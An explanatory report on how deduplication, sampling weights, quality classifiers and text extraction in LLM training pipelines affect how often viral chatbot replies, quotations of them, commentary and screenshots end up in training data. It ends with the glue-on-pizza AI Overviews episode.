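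The program also removes duplicate copies of commentary that other sites reprint. Lee and colleagues found that many near-duplicates in RealNews were the same article on several news sites with slightly different formatting. If fifty newspapers carry one agency report about a chatbot, the program will leave most of the report's text in only one of them. Commentary reliably remains only if its writer composed it independently.

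They also warn that the program might delete only the text that credits a source, because such text often recurs across documents. A model would then learn the content without its source. With a viral output, the program could delete a stock paragraph explaining that a chatbot wrote the words but keep the short quotation below it.

Because the match has to be exact, small differences protect a quotation from deduplication. If one site uses curly apostrophes and another uses straight ones, every "I'm" and "don't" interrupts the match unless the developer standardizes punctuation first. Journalists also often break up quotations. A 60-word passage with "the chatbot wrote" in the middle becomes two 30-word passages, both below the limit.

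The program can reduce a retyped copy to fragments. In a long transcript with one word in twenty wrong at random, about 40% of the words lie in error-free runs of at least 38 words. If the correct transcript is elsewhere in the corpus, the program would delete those runs and leave the other 60% of the words.

### Repeated paragraphs and lines

Some developers compare whole paragraphs instead, which takes less computation. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019), a pipeline from Facebook, converts each paragraph to lower case, replaces its numbers with a placeholder, and strips punctuation and accents. It then hashes the result and removes paragraphs whose hashes have already appeared. Duplicated paragraphs made up 70% of the text in a Common Crawl snapshot, much of it menus, cookie warnings and contact details.

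This method can remove a quotation if the writer sets the chatbot's reply apart as its own paragraph, because that paragraph will match the same one on other pages, even if only some of them use curly apostrophes. There is no minimum length, so it can remove a reply of six words. But if the writer puts the reply inside a sentence of their own, the hash of the whole paragraph changes and the quotation stays, however long it is.

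Some copies also survive because memory limits how many paragraphs can be compared at once. Wenzek and colleagues divided each snapshot into 1,600 shards and compared paragraphs across only 50 shards at a time, about 3% of the snapshot. A paragraph quoted on a thousand pages could therefore survive in each of the 32 resulting blocks. On a sample shard, 42% of the characters remained after comparing paragraphs only within that shard, and 28% remained after comparing across 100 shards.

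The FLUX pipeline tolerates small differences within a paragraph, so it can catch a quotation with a few words of introduction. It will usually keep a paragraph that is half quotation and half analysis.

Other pipelines compare single lines. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) gives Meta's LLaMA as an example of line-level deduplication. A line in a web page's text is often a full paragraph, so the result for quotations is similar. FineWeb's builders left this step out after it produced worse models.

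### Removing pages with similar meanings

Unlike these methods, semantic deduplication can detect a paraphrase, because it compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in exactly the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated.

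The best-known version is *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023), which computes an embedding for every document and groups the embeddings into clusters with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each one to the nearest of a chosen number of centers. It then compares documents only within their cluster and removes those whose embeddings are too close to another's. With a thousand clusters of equal size, this takes about a thousandth as many comparisons as checking every pair. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) illustrates the aim with two differently worded advertisements for sports shoes. A method based on word sequences would keep both.

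Abbas and colleagues removed 50% of the data from part of LAION, a collection of images with captions, which halved the training time with minimal loss of performance. They also report improvements over earlier methods on C4. NVIDIA's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) used a similar method to remove about 30% of its training video. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) applied one to a corpus about manufacturing, with 1,000 clusters and a distance threshold of 0.15, which would correspond to a cosine similarity of 0.85. Together with MinHash, this removed about 80% of the documents.

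Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures for general web text, from *CuraWeb*, a corpus that the Chinese company Meituan built from Common Crawl. MinHash, which compares word sequences, cut the corpus from about 23.3 billion documents to 7.97 billion. Semantic deduplication then removed 19.4% of the remaining documents as redundant, leaving 6.42 billion.

However, they found that the two main types of pages MinHash had missed were templated pages, such as salary calculators for different states, and repeated crawls of a page that had changed a little. Some groups of templated pages contained hundreds of thousands of documents. Retellings of the same news event may be a small part of the 19.4%.

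The method also produces many false positives. Pipelines commonly remove a document if its cosine similarity to another is above 0.95. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label pairs of documents at different levels of similarity, and report false-positive rates of 54.5% for pairs between 0.95 and 0.96, and 37.5% even for pairs above 0.99. They therefore score each document using several neighbors. A neighbor above 0.99 adds 8 points, one between 0.95 and 0.96 adds 5, and the program removes the document only if its total exceeds 10. This lowered the two error rates to 29.7% and 28.0%.

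Since no single neighbor can add more than 8 points, two almost identical reports with no other close neighbors would both stay. But if hundreds of sites covered a reply in nearly the same way, voting would remove much of that coverage.

#### Reports, translations and opposing retellings

Two news reports of the same chatbot reply will probably have similar embeddings if both are short and give the same facts in a similar order. Whether they are similar enough to count as duplicates depends on the threshold and the embedding model, because a similarity of 0.95 can mean quite different things in different models. Longer articles differ more. If one goes on to discuss the company's share price and the other includes an interview with a psychologist, their embeddings will differ too, and K-means may place them in different clusters. The program would then never compare them, because it only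 compares pages within a cluster. A roundup of the year's technology news that mentions the reply in one paragraph will not, in practice, be removed as a duplicate of either report, since its embedding summarizes the entire page.

Embedding-based deduplication also depends on how a pipeline handles long documents. The *ManufactuBERT* pipeline splits documents into chunks of 512 tokens and averages the chunk embeddings, so a quotation in one chunk has little influence on a long article's embedding. Li and colleagues rejected one embedding model, jina-v3, because it gave too much weight to the beginning of a document. With such a model, two articles that open with the same account of the incident might count as duplicates even if their conclusions disagree.

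A translation is a purer test because only the wording changes. If the embedding model was trained on both languages, the embeddings of a report and its translation should be close together. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, translated 1,000 texts into Chinese, French and German and calculated how a training step on each version would adjust a model's parameters. In weaker models, the adjustments for a text and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English texts. In more capable models, they became increasingly similar, so those models may treat translations more like repetitions.

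A hostile retelling and an admiring one are harder to tell apart. One writer says the chatbot threatened a user and should be shut down, while another says it stood up for itself and deserves sympathy. The subject, the names and most of the events are the same in both, and these tend to dominate an embedding. A strict similarity threshold would probably keep both, but a looser one could treat them as duplicates and drop one of the two opinions from the corpus.

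Which page is kept could then matter more than how many are removed. *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2026) describes SemDeDup as preferring to keep documents near the center of their cluster. If most retellings of a reply are hostile, the center is likely to be hostile too, and SemDeDup would remove the admiring version. The paper also describes D4, which applies MinHash and SemDeDup and then removes documents too close to a cluster's center, so it would also remove some of the most typical accounts.

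#### Cost and use

Semantic deduplication takes a lot of computing power because a neural network has to process every document. NVIDIA offers it in its data-preparation software and says it requires graphics processors (GPUs), whereas MinHash and suffix arrays can run on ordinary processors. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 GPUs to embed 260 gigabytes of text for *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), a study of test questions in training data. At four bytes per token, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would be about 60,000 gigabytes and take the same GPUs around 460 days. Developers can greatly reduce this time by using a smaller embedding model and running MinHash first. The model that Li and colleagues chose has 300 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in Spiesberger and colleagues' model, and only had to process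 the documents that remained after MinHash.

According to Li and colleagues, MinHash remains the dominant deduplication method, and semantic deduplication is a more recent extension. The benefits of semantic deduplication may not always justify the computation it requires. Sachdeva and colleagues compared 22 ways of selecting training data from C4 and found that methods aimed at broad coverage, among which they include SemDeDup, often only matched training on the full dataset. Having a language model rate the quality of each document did better. It seems safest to assume that most large text corpora were built without removing paraphrases, though CuraWeb is one of the exceptions.

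### How many retellings survive

Spiesberger and colleagues measured most directly what word matching misses, though only for programming problems. Developers try to remove the questions used in benchmarks, the standard tests for models, from training data so that models can't answer them from memory. The researchers searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data for semantic duplicates of such questions, texts that pose the same task in other words or supply the idea needed to solve it. They used embeddings to find candidates and a language model to judge them.

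Every problem in the MBPP benchmark and 75.9% of those in the CodeForces benchmark had at least one semantic duplicate. The researchers then applied published removal methods to these duplicates. MinHash combined with a search for shared 13-word sequences removed 0.09% of the CodeForces duplicates and none of the MBPP ones. All the methods together removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones.

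Word matching would probably catch slightly more retellings of a chatbot's reply than it did solutions to these programming tasks, because two news reports will at least share the names of the chatbot and its maker, and often a quoted phrase, while two programs can solve the same problem without sharing a variable name. But as the example of the 100-word quotation showed, a few shared phrases are far from enough for MinHash to match two pages, so the conclusion for whole-page methods should be much the same.

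Kazdan and colleagues measured similarity across a whole corpus. They computed embeddings for about 190 million documents from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, and looked up the nearest neighbor of each document in samples of different sizes. Some increase in similarity is inevitable, since a larger sample gives every document more chances of a close match. If N embeddings were spread evenly over d dimensions, the average gap to the nearest neighbor, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity, would shrink in proportion to

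N^(−2/d)

The samples followed a power law of this kind up to about a million documents. Beyond 10 million, the gap shrank much faster than the law predicted.

A developer who checks a small sample for paraphrases will therefore underestimate how many the full corpus contains. For example, if 2,000 of 10 billion documents retell a viral output, a random sample of a million will contain 0.2 of them on average, so the developer will most likely see none.

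Kazdan and colleagues repeated the measurement on a corpus of 44 million documents written by language models, where the gap began to shrink faster at about a tenth of the size. If people increasingly ask chatbots to summarize the news, including news about chatbots, the summaries could add many retellings that differ mainly in wording.

### Does deduplication favor talk about the reply over the reply itself?

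Deduplication could shift a corpus from what a chatbot said toward what people said about it, because copies of a viral output are alike and easy to remove, while commentary varies from writer to writer and stays. The strongest form of this argument assumes that developers remove repeated passages, that quotations are long enough to qualify for removal, and that the commentary passes the quality filters.

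A weaker form requires only whole-page deduplication. Suppose 1,000 pages repost a 400-word transcript with almost nothing else, and 1,000 articles, each 800 words long, quote the same part of it. If MinHash reduces the reposts to one page and keeps all the articles, the balance changes as follows.

| Length of the quotation in each article | Words of commentary per word from the chatbot, before deduplication | After whole-page deduplication | After removing repeated passages as well |
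|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 1.8 | 31 | 31 |
| 100 words | 1.4 | 7 | 1,750 |

Whole-page deduplication shifts the balance toward commentary in both cases. It also changes how often a model trains on each part of the transcript. With 25-word quotations, 1,001 copies of the quoted line remain, but only one copy of the other 375 words, which include the conversation that led up to the line and might explain it.

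Removing repeated passages has a large effect only on long quotations. If a thousand articles quote the same hundred words, it leaves one copy of them, but it leaves every copy of a 25-word punchline. The strong form of the argument is therefore wrong about short, memorable lines, which people are most likely to quote.

Developers differ on whether they remove repeated passages. Olmo 3's developers do so as their last deduplication step. FineWeb's do not, and Li and colleagues describe only exact hashing, MinHash and the semantic step. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the company behind FLUX, reports tests of several combinations on models with 1 billion parameters. Exact matching with MinHash gave an average benchmark score of 48.20%, and adding substring removal raised it to 49.15%. The best Bloom filter setting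 reached 49.22%, and the company chose a Bloom filter. These differences are small for models trained on only 20 billion tokens, so they give other developers little reason to adopt or abandon substring removal.

The evidence on the length of quotations is indirect. A reply of average length from the SHARECHAT collection, quoted in full, is far above the 50-token limit. But the studies of political quotations found that most people trim what they quote. In the French news data, an average of 9.4% of an article was copied from another article. In an 800-word article, that would be about 75 words, or 100 tokens, which is enough to be removed if it were all in one piece. But much of the copied material was agency text, and quotations from a speaker are probably shorter. Two 15-word sentences come to about 40 tokens and would stay in the corpus.

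Commentary has to pass quality filters, which remove some kinds of writing more often than others. Wenzek and colleagues scored pages by how well a language model trained on Wikipedia could predict their text. Journalism scored well, while conversational blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums often ended up in the worst third. Wenzek and colleagues kept all three parts of the corpus, but a developer who used only the best third would lose many of these comments. Li and colleagues' quality model, which did not target opinions as such, removed pages from online communities at a substantially higher rate than average, mainly for garbled text, broken sentences and similar faults of form.

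A newspaper's analysis of a viral reply therefore has a good chance of staying in the corpus, better than that of a thread of jokes about the same reply. Filters that select for a subject can remove more of this material. Li and colleagues found that three subject categories made up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu, while the top three in CuraWeb made up 26.5%. A corpus so concentrated on educational material probably contains less discussion of a chatbot's outburst.

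The order of the steps can also matter. If a developer cuts a long quotation out of a short blog post before checking quality, the post may fail because it is now too short or no longer makes sense, and the commentary is then lost too. Li and colleagues filter for quality before they deduplicate, so they assess each page with the quotation still in place. Their semantic deduplication step then removes whole pages, including the commentary, and leaves the quotations intact on the pages that remain. A corpus built this way contains less coverage of a heavily reported reply, but the ratio of the chatbot's words to commentary about them may hardly change.

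## Duplicate counts and quality scores as sampling weights

Global deduplication may leave only one page from a cluster of near-identical reposts, but that page can still appear in training many times. Some developers count the copies before deleting them, then repeat the remaining page according to the count. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) call this rehydration in *FineWeb2*, which presents a counterpart to the FineWeb dataset for more than a thousand languages other than English. In the formula for effective exposure, rehydration raises w, the number of times training uses a surviving document, so a viral output can regain some of the weight it lost in deduplication.

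Other developers repeat documents according to a quality score, or combine the score with the duplicate count. The schemes described here all come from open pipelines. *K2-V2* calls the data behind frontier models a "black box", and outsiders mostly cannot tell whether closed laboratories use similar schemes.

### Repeating pages by their number of copies

One schedule comes from TxT360, an open dataset from the team that later built K2-V2. According to Penedo and colleagues, it repeats documents 3 times if they have 2 to 5 duplicates, 5 times if they have 5 to 100, 8 times if they have 101 to 1,000, and 10 times if they have more than 1,000. K2-V2 uses the same weights but starts the second band at 6. The team chose the weights by judgment, with some guidance from small experiments. It preferred a few fixed levels to exact counts because duplication is only an indirect sign of quality.

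The schedule restores only a small part of a very popular page's original weight, but it gives a page with two copies more weight than it originally had.

| Copies of the page | Times repeated | Repetitions per original copy | Share of K2-V2's web text that comes from its high-quality subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 29% |
| 2 to 5 | 3 | 1.5 to 0.6 | 50% |
| 6 to 100 | 5 | 0.83 to 0.05 | 65% |
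| 101 to 1,000 | 8 | 0.08 to 0.008 | 69% |
| More than 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 or less | 58% |

The last column follows from the proportions in K2-V2's training mix. The team selected about 22% of its web pages as a high-quality subset, using a small language model and a score for presentation, such as headings and lists. Training draws on this subset more heavily than on other pages, so all the percentages overstate the subset's share of the raw web. But if the extra weight is similar in every band, pages with copies really are much more likely to be in the subset than pages without, and the share falls again only for the most-copied pages.

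This pattern fits the team's finding that clusters of 1,000 or more documents were usually disclaimers and other standard text. Oddly, the schedule still gives the largest clusters the highest weight. This has little practical effect because pages with more than 1,000 copies make up only about 0.009% of the training mix.

Cluster size is also only a rough measure of popularity, because it includes repeated crawls of the same page. The K2-V2 team welcomes this and calls the number of years a document stays online a simple but effective sign of quality. Exact copies may also count for less than altered ones, because the team removed many identical documents before it looked for near-duplicates and recorded cluster statistics only at the later step. Two hundred identical pages might therefore add far less to the count than two hundred reposts with different usernames and dates.

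### FineWeb2's weights

Penedo and colleagues object that TxT360's bands suit only a dataset of a certain size. Duplicate clusters are smaller in a smaller corpus, so the same bands would repeat a popular Swahili page only as often as a moderately popular English one. They also found that heavily duplicated documents are generally of lower quality, and argue that developers should repeat them less.

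They first trained separate models on documents from different ranges of cluster size, for example one on documents without duplicates and another on documents with three or four copies. They then found a method that needed less compute and could be applied to every language. Their pipeline deduplicates before it filters, so they could calculate the percentage of remaining documents at each cluster size that failed the quality filters, which are rules adapted from FineWeb's. The failure rates closely matched the results of the training experiments.

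The cluster size with the lowest failure rate gets a weight of 10. Every size with a failure rate above that of the whole corpus gets a weight of 1, and the researchers interpolate for the sizes in between. If r(k) is the failure rate for clusters of k documents, R is the overall rate and m is the lowest rate, a straight-line interpolation gives

w(k) = 1 + 9 · (R − r(k)) / (R − m)

for every size whose failure rate is no higher than R.

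In French, failure rates are high for documents with no duplicates, lower for documents with some, and high again for the most-repeated ones, especially the top 0.1%. Most of the other languages the researchers checked have a similar U-shaped curve, shifted according to the size of the corpus. In tests with models of 1.46 billion parameters, rehydration generally improved performance, even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little or not at all.

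Documents with the same number of copies get the same weight, so the weight provides little information about any single document. If most pages with 200 copies are cookie notices, a transcript with 200 copies also gets a weight of 1, even if it would easily pass every filter.

In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) use a simpler rule for a corpus of European Portuguese built from Portugal's national web archive. They weight pages in proportion to cluster size, but cap the weight for very large clusters, which they regard as a sign of spam or boilerplate. Pages at the cap still have a high weight, whereas FineWeb2's method can reduce the weight of such pages to 1. The weights are optional metadata, so developers can ignore them. The archive crawls some news sites daily, so an article that stayed online unchanged for two months could form a cluster of about sixty copies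 without being reposted.

### A transcript with 200 reposts

Suppose 200 pages repost a transcript with so little added text that they all end up in one cluster, and a crawler saved each page once. Global deduplication without rehydration leaves one copy. TxT360's schedule repeats that copy 8 times, or 4% of the original number. It would also repeat it 8 times for 1,000 reposts, and only 10 times for a million.

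FineWeb2's method assigns a weight from 1 to 10, and calculating it requires the dataset's own filter rejection rates. Suppose, hypothetically, that the filters reject 50% of all documents and 30% at the cluster size with the lowest rejection rate. If they reject 45% of documents with 200 copies, the weight is 1 + 9 × 5/20, or 3.25. If they reject 55%, the weight is 1. Since FineWeb2 excludes English, a developer would need to work out a separate curve before applying the method to an English transcript. For the Portuguese corpus, one would need to know how fast the weights rise and where they are capped.

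A transcript gets much more exposure from 200 reposts if people add enough of their own text to split the cluster than if they repost it unchanged. Under TxT360's schedule, 40 clusters of five reposts each would produce 120 repetitions in total, and 100 pairs would produce 300, more than the original 200. If none of the 200 pages matched another, all of them would stay, with a weight of 1 each.

The weight can also depend on the source of the surviving page. K2-V2 uses a weight of only 2 for documents that appear more than once and come from sources other than Common Crawl. If the surviving copy were a Hacker News discussion, the weight would apparently fall from 8 to 2.

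Pages in K2-V2's high-quality subset can also enter training a second way. The team had a language model from Mistral write questions and answers about each page, then appended them to the page's full text as a new document. A transcript in the subset could therefore appear again, followed by a question about what the chatbot had threatened to do and the Mistral model's answer. These additions and the different weights of the sources make 8 only a rough guide to how often K2-V2 would train on the transcript.

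### How quality classifiers treat transcripts and commentary

Some developers now use a trained classifier to decide which pages stay in the corpus, and only those pages can be repeated. *DataComp-LM* built its classifier with fastText, a fast and simple program, and trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, and half were a random sample of web pages from RefinedWeb. The classifier scores a page by its words and pairs of words, and *DataComp-LM* kept the 10% of pages with the highest scores.

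The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, reportedly written mostly by language models, and from high-scoring posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier thus favors pages that resemble either a chatbot's answer to a request or a popular explanation for beginners.

With this choice of examples, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on the selected pages averaged 41.0 on 22 tasks, compared with 35.7 when Wikipedia supplied the good examples. The TxT360 developers also saw a benefit. In the Hugging Face thread *Comparison with DCLM-baseline*, they reported that a model trained on about 800 billion tokens of the DataComp-LM dataset scored about 36 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while a model trained on TxT360 scored close to random guessing. The two models scored similarly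 on another test. *DataComp-LM* partly inspired the high-quality subset in K2-V2.

An ordinary helpful chatbot answer, such as a clear list of steps for repairing a bicycle, probably scores high. But replies usually go viral because they are unlike ordinary answers, and a threat or a declaration of love may score lower because it shares little vocabulary with the good examples. A transcript in which the chatbot explains itself calmly for several paragraphs before saying something alarming could score higher. These are inferences from the training examples, but the *DataComp-LM* tools are public, so someone could test them by scoring a collection of viral transcripts.

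The classifier scores the whole page, so commentary around a quoted reply affects the score. An article that explains to general readers why a language model might produce a threat resembles the Reddit explanations, and would probably score higher than the bare transcript or a page of jokes about it. The quoted reply would then stay in the corpus along with the explanation. K2-V2's selection also favors longer documents. Pages in its high-quality subset average about 1,200 words, compared with 544 for all its web pages, so a short post with one pasted reply is less likely to be chosen.

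Small differences between copies can also affect the outcome. For *Zyda-2*, which combines several open datasets, Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues (2024) compared documents that their software had matched as duplicates. Quality scores often varied significantly between documents whose text differed only slightly. The researchers suggest that the classifiers may not be robust, or that some of the matches were wrong.

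If scores vary this much, a much-reposted transcript has more chances to pass the filter when a developer filters before deduplicating, because only one of the 200 reposts has to score well. The FineWeb2 and *DataComp-LM* teams deduplicated first, so they assessed only the copies that remained.

### Repeating pages by quality

The number of times a document is repeated can also depend on its quality score. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They used DCLM-baseline, the 3.8-trillion-token dataset that the *DataComp-LM* team selected with its classifier, which still contains many duplicates. They chose 138 billion tokens from it in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection.

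| How the researchers chose the text | Average score on 22 tasks | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of duplicates as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Deduplicate everything, then choose at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Choose at random without deduplicating | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy of each document with at least seven duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Up to four copies, with more for higher-ranked documents | 46.0 | 44.2 |
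| One copy of each of the highest-ranked documents | 46.1 | 46.0 |

Random guessing scores about 25 on MMLU, so the model trained on whole groups of duplicates learned almost nothing that this test measures. Heavy repetition did harm, but random selection worked better when the data had not been deduplicated. In that data, a document with 50 copies has 50 chances of being selected, though it will rarely appear more than once or twice in so small a sample. Fang and colleagues conclude that documents with many duplicates tend to be better than average in this dataset.

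Tokpanov and colleagues doubted this after looking at highly repeated documents in DCLM-baseline and FineWeb-Edu. Most seemed to be standard introductions and other website features, and the most frequent duplicate in DCLM-baseline was a spam message. Both observations can be correct if quality is highest at a moderate number of copies, as FineWeb2's U-shaped curve suggests. A threshold of seven duplicates includes both the good documents in the middle of the range and the spam at the top, but the middle has far more documents. It is uncertain where a transcript with 200 copies falls, and this probably depends on the dataset.

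For the last two rows of the table, the researchers ranked each document by its classifier score and by its number of duplicates, and used the worse of the two ranks. A viral transcript that the classifier scored poorly would therefore rank low no matter how many people had reposted it.

Repeating the best documents brought no benefit in that experiment because there was plenty of good text. The researchers then limited the pool to 280 billion tokens, duplicates included, and ranked documents by classifier score alone. Using each selected document about three times gave an average score of 40.4. Giving better documents more copies, up to five, raised it to 41.2. The gain is small, but it supports their view that a good document can be worth repeating many times before adding a new but poor one.

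The sampling method separates the number of times a document is repeated in training from the number of copies on the web. It first uses the document's rank to set t, the target number of repetitions. If the pool contains n copies, the program makes t draws for each copy and includes it with probability 1/n on each draw, so the expected total is n × t × 1/n = t. With a target of 4, the model would train on the transcript with 200 reposts four times on average, and the average would be the same for 20 or 2,000 reposts if the target didn't change. When the target depends only on the classifier's score, the transcript's popularity no longer affects how often the model is expected to train on it.

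## What text-only corpora keep of a screenshot

A screenshot of a chatbot's reply usually adds none of the reply's words to a text-only corpus, so deduplication and sampling weights have no text to act on. In a web page's code, an image is a short tag with the file's address and sometimes a description. Text extractors collect the writing between tags and normally drop the image tag. If someone posts "look at this" above a screenshot of a 400-word reply, the extracted text is "look at this" and whatever else the site prints on the page. Such posts don't increase the reply's effective exposure, however many there are. A page that short would probably also fail a length filter.

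The words in a screenshot can still get into a text corpus if someone types them out in an image description, a comment or an article.

### Descriptions, captions and comments

Alt text is a description people can attach to an image, mainly for blind readers who use software that reads pages aloud. A screenshot of a chat is an image of text, so the most useful alt text would repeat its words, and in principle it could be a complete transcript.

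Few people write alt text. *Barriers and Opportunities to Accessible Social Media Content Authoring* (2021) cites an analysis by Gleason and colleagues that found it on 0.1% of more than a million Twitter images. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a critique of image collections used in AI, gives the same percentage but for 9.2 million tweets. The million images were probably the ones attached to those tweets. Twitter had left the feature off by default, and even users who had turned it on did not always write a description. *Alt-Text with Context* (2023) reports that as many as 98% of images uploaded to Twitter had no alt text, even after the company had made the feature widely available. At that rate, about 20 of every 1,000 screenshots would have a description. The figure is more than three years old, and habits may have changed.

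Many alt-text descriptions would not preserve the reply anyway. *Alt-Text with Context* calls their quality inconsistent, and a user who writes "funny chatbot answer" has commented on the reply without transcribing it. Alt text and the file name are both part of the image tag, so an extractor that drops the tag loses both, even if the alt text is a perfect transcript. File names sometimes appear as alt text, which *Multimodal datasets* lists as a common fault, but a name like "screenshot-47.png" contains none of the reply.

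Captions are more likely to be kept because they are ordinary text on the page. But they are short, and publishers often illustrate a story about a chatbot with a stock photograph. In May 2024, when Google's search engine advised users to put glue on pizza, one news site ran a picture captioned as Google's AI logo at a congress in Poznan. Another outlet's caption paraphrased the advice about glue.

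Comments below a post are less predictable. Someone may retype the best line to joke about it, which adds a quotation to the page. Perhaps more often, people react to the picture without quoting it, with remarks such as "why is it so angry?". Without the image, a model would train on a conversation about something missing from the text.

### Why people share pictures of text

*Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) gives six reasons, with examples from Twitter (now X), Facebook and Instagram. People use screenshots to move a post from one platform to another, to keep evidence in case the author deletes it, and to combine several posts in one picture. They also use them to mark up a post, to joke with an invented one, and to discuss a post without adding to its views or notifying its author.

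Most of these reasons apply to chatbot replies, which usually begin in a private window with no repost button. Platforms also make links unattractive. Zaki and colleagues show that Facebook displays only a minimal preview of a linked tweet, and they believe it does this to discourage sharing from other sites. Readers likewise have to open a link to a chatbot conversation to see the reply, while a screenshot shows it immediately. And since a developer may change the chatbot the next day, a user who wants to prove what it wrote has good reason to save a screenshot.

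The study includes no survey or count, so it cannot show how common any of the six reasons is. Two studies it cites come closer, but they cover why people take or use screenshots in general. Mottelson found that less than 40% of the screenshots people take on their phones come from social media apps. Cramer and colleagues found in a survey that people mainly use screenshots to document things, share funny posts, keep evidence and promote activities. The proportion of a viral chatbot reply's copies that are images is presumably high, but nobody seems to have measured it.

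Some screenshots also contain other screenshots. Zaki and colleagues found a Facebook page that had posted a screenshot of an Instagram post, which contained a screenshot of a tweet. The tweet's words appear as text only on its original page. The researchers also point out that screenshots circulate in private groups on WhatsApp, Telegram and similar services, which web crawlers can't enter.

### When the original is out of reach

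The loss of the image would matter less if the crawler could save the original post. This is possible with a tweet, since the post was text on a public page before anyone took a screenshot of it. But *Web Archives for Verifying Attribution in Twitter Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2025) reports that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine held readable copies of only 69 of 1,571 tweets shown in screenshots, or 4.4%. The study's software, which searched by username, date and text, found 64 of the 69 with no false matches, so poor searching does not explain the low number.

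This is not an estimate for viral posts. Most of the researchers' initial screenshots came from a collection that automated scrapers made by working through lists of tweets in public datasets, and people are more likely to archive a famous post than an ordinary one. Common Crawl also makes its own selection of pages, so a tweet missing from one archive may be in the other.

Collecting posts from X in bulk has become harder. Twitter ended free access to its API, the interface through which programs retrieve posts, in February 2023, and Zaki and colleagues call the current price prohibitive. Crawlers can try to read the public pages instead, if the site doesn't block them or require a login. The researchers collected 24 screenshots after Twitter's web address changed to x.com in May 2024. The archive had a usable copy of the tweet for two of them and a copy that would not display for five.

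Some developers can pay for access that others lack. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, according to 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith*. News publishers have also sold access. Axios' *Google's AI summaries cause headaches and spawn memes* (2024) mentions a deal News Corp had just made with OpenAI, while the New York Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train and run ChatGPT. These deals affect viral outputs because news articles are the most likely place for a chatbot's reply to appear as typed text. If a publisher blocks crawlers and licenses its archive to one company, that company's corpus can include the article while a corpus built from Common Crawl does not.

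A developer who licenses every post on a forum gets the titles, the comments and any retyped lines as text, but the screenshots are still images. If the chatbot's reply in a screenshot came from a private conversation that the user never shared through a public link, there is no original page to license or crawl.

### Glue on pizza

The words in a screenshot can become text on several sites, as happened with Google's AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries placed above the ordinary search results. Google announced their release to American users on May 14, 2024, and soon afterward a screenshot on X showed one recommending glue for pizza. In Live Science's *Google's AI tells users to add glue to their pizza*, the journalist Ben Turner typed out the sentence from the picture, including the advice to "add about ⅛ cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce". 404 Media also quoted it and traced it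 to a joke that a Reddit user called Fucksmith had posted 11 years earlier. A blogger then copied 404 Media's paragraph, including the glue advice, into Pixel Envy's *Google’s A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza*.

A text-only crawl would lose the screenshot but could pick up the sentence from all three sites. Deduplication would probably not remove it from any of them, because it is only 18 words long. The copies differ slightly because Turner wrote the fraction as a single character and 404 Media wrote it as "1/8".

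Other differences are larger. *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024), in Fortune, quoted the advice as "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce". Roytburg may have been quoting a different answer from Google, or the wording may have changed in retelling, as it did with Obama's line about the cave. A model trained on the text of these pages could not check either version against the screenshot.

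By June, Google had stopped showing overviews for the searches that had produced the glue advice. That month, 9to5Google reported that Colin McMillen, a developer, had found Google recommending glue again, this time for a search about how much glue to add to pizza. The answer cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake, according to Roytburg, who relays a report in The Verge. Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) also describes the new answer as drawing on news coverage of the old one. When Fortune's reporters tried similar searches, no overview appeared.

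This last step was retrieval at answer time, not training, although BGR told its readers that reports like its own would "continue to train" Google's Gemini model. In retrieval, a system looks up pages after the user asks a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer, without changing the model's parameters. The company's May 30 blog post, *AI Overviews*, explains that the feature works with Google's search ranking and is meant to show only information that top results support. The first glue answer, which Google attributes to forum content, had the same kind of source.

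In retrieval, a single page can determine the answer if it ranks high enough, especially when few pages discuss the question. When people asked how many rocks they should eat, the overview relied on a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished, because hardly anyone had written seriously about the subject. One Business Insider article may likewise have been enough to produce the glue answer. In training, one page among billions would have little effect unless something made it unusually influential.

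The news articles may have entered training corpora later. Testing whether they changed a model would require a model trained after May 2024 with search turned off.

### Lost prompts and invented replies

People who describe a screenshot in words often leave out what the user typed. Turner's article lists the advice to eat a rock a day among other false claims, but it does not give the question. Google says that practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and that some of the strange searches seemed designed to produce errors. The answer was still absurd, but it reads differently to someone who knows that the question assumed people eat rocks. With chatbots, leaving out the prompt can completely change the meaning of the output. A threat that sounds spontaneous in a headline may have followed a request to write dialogue for a villain.

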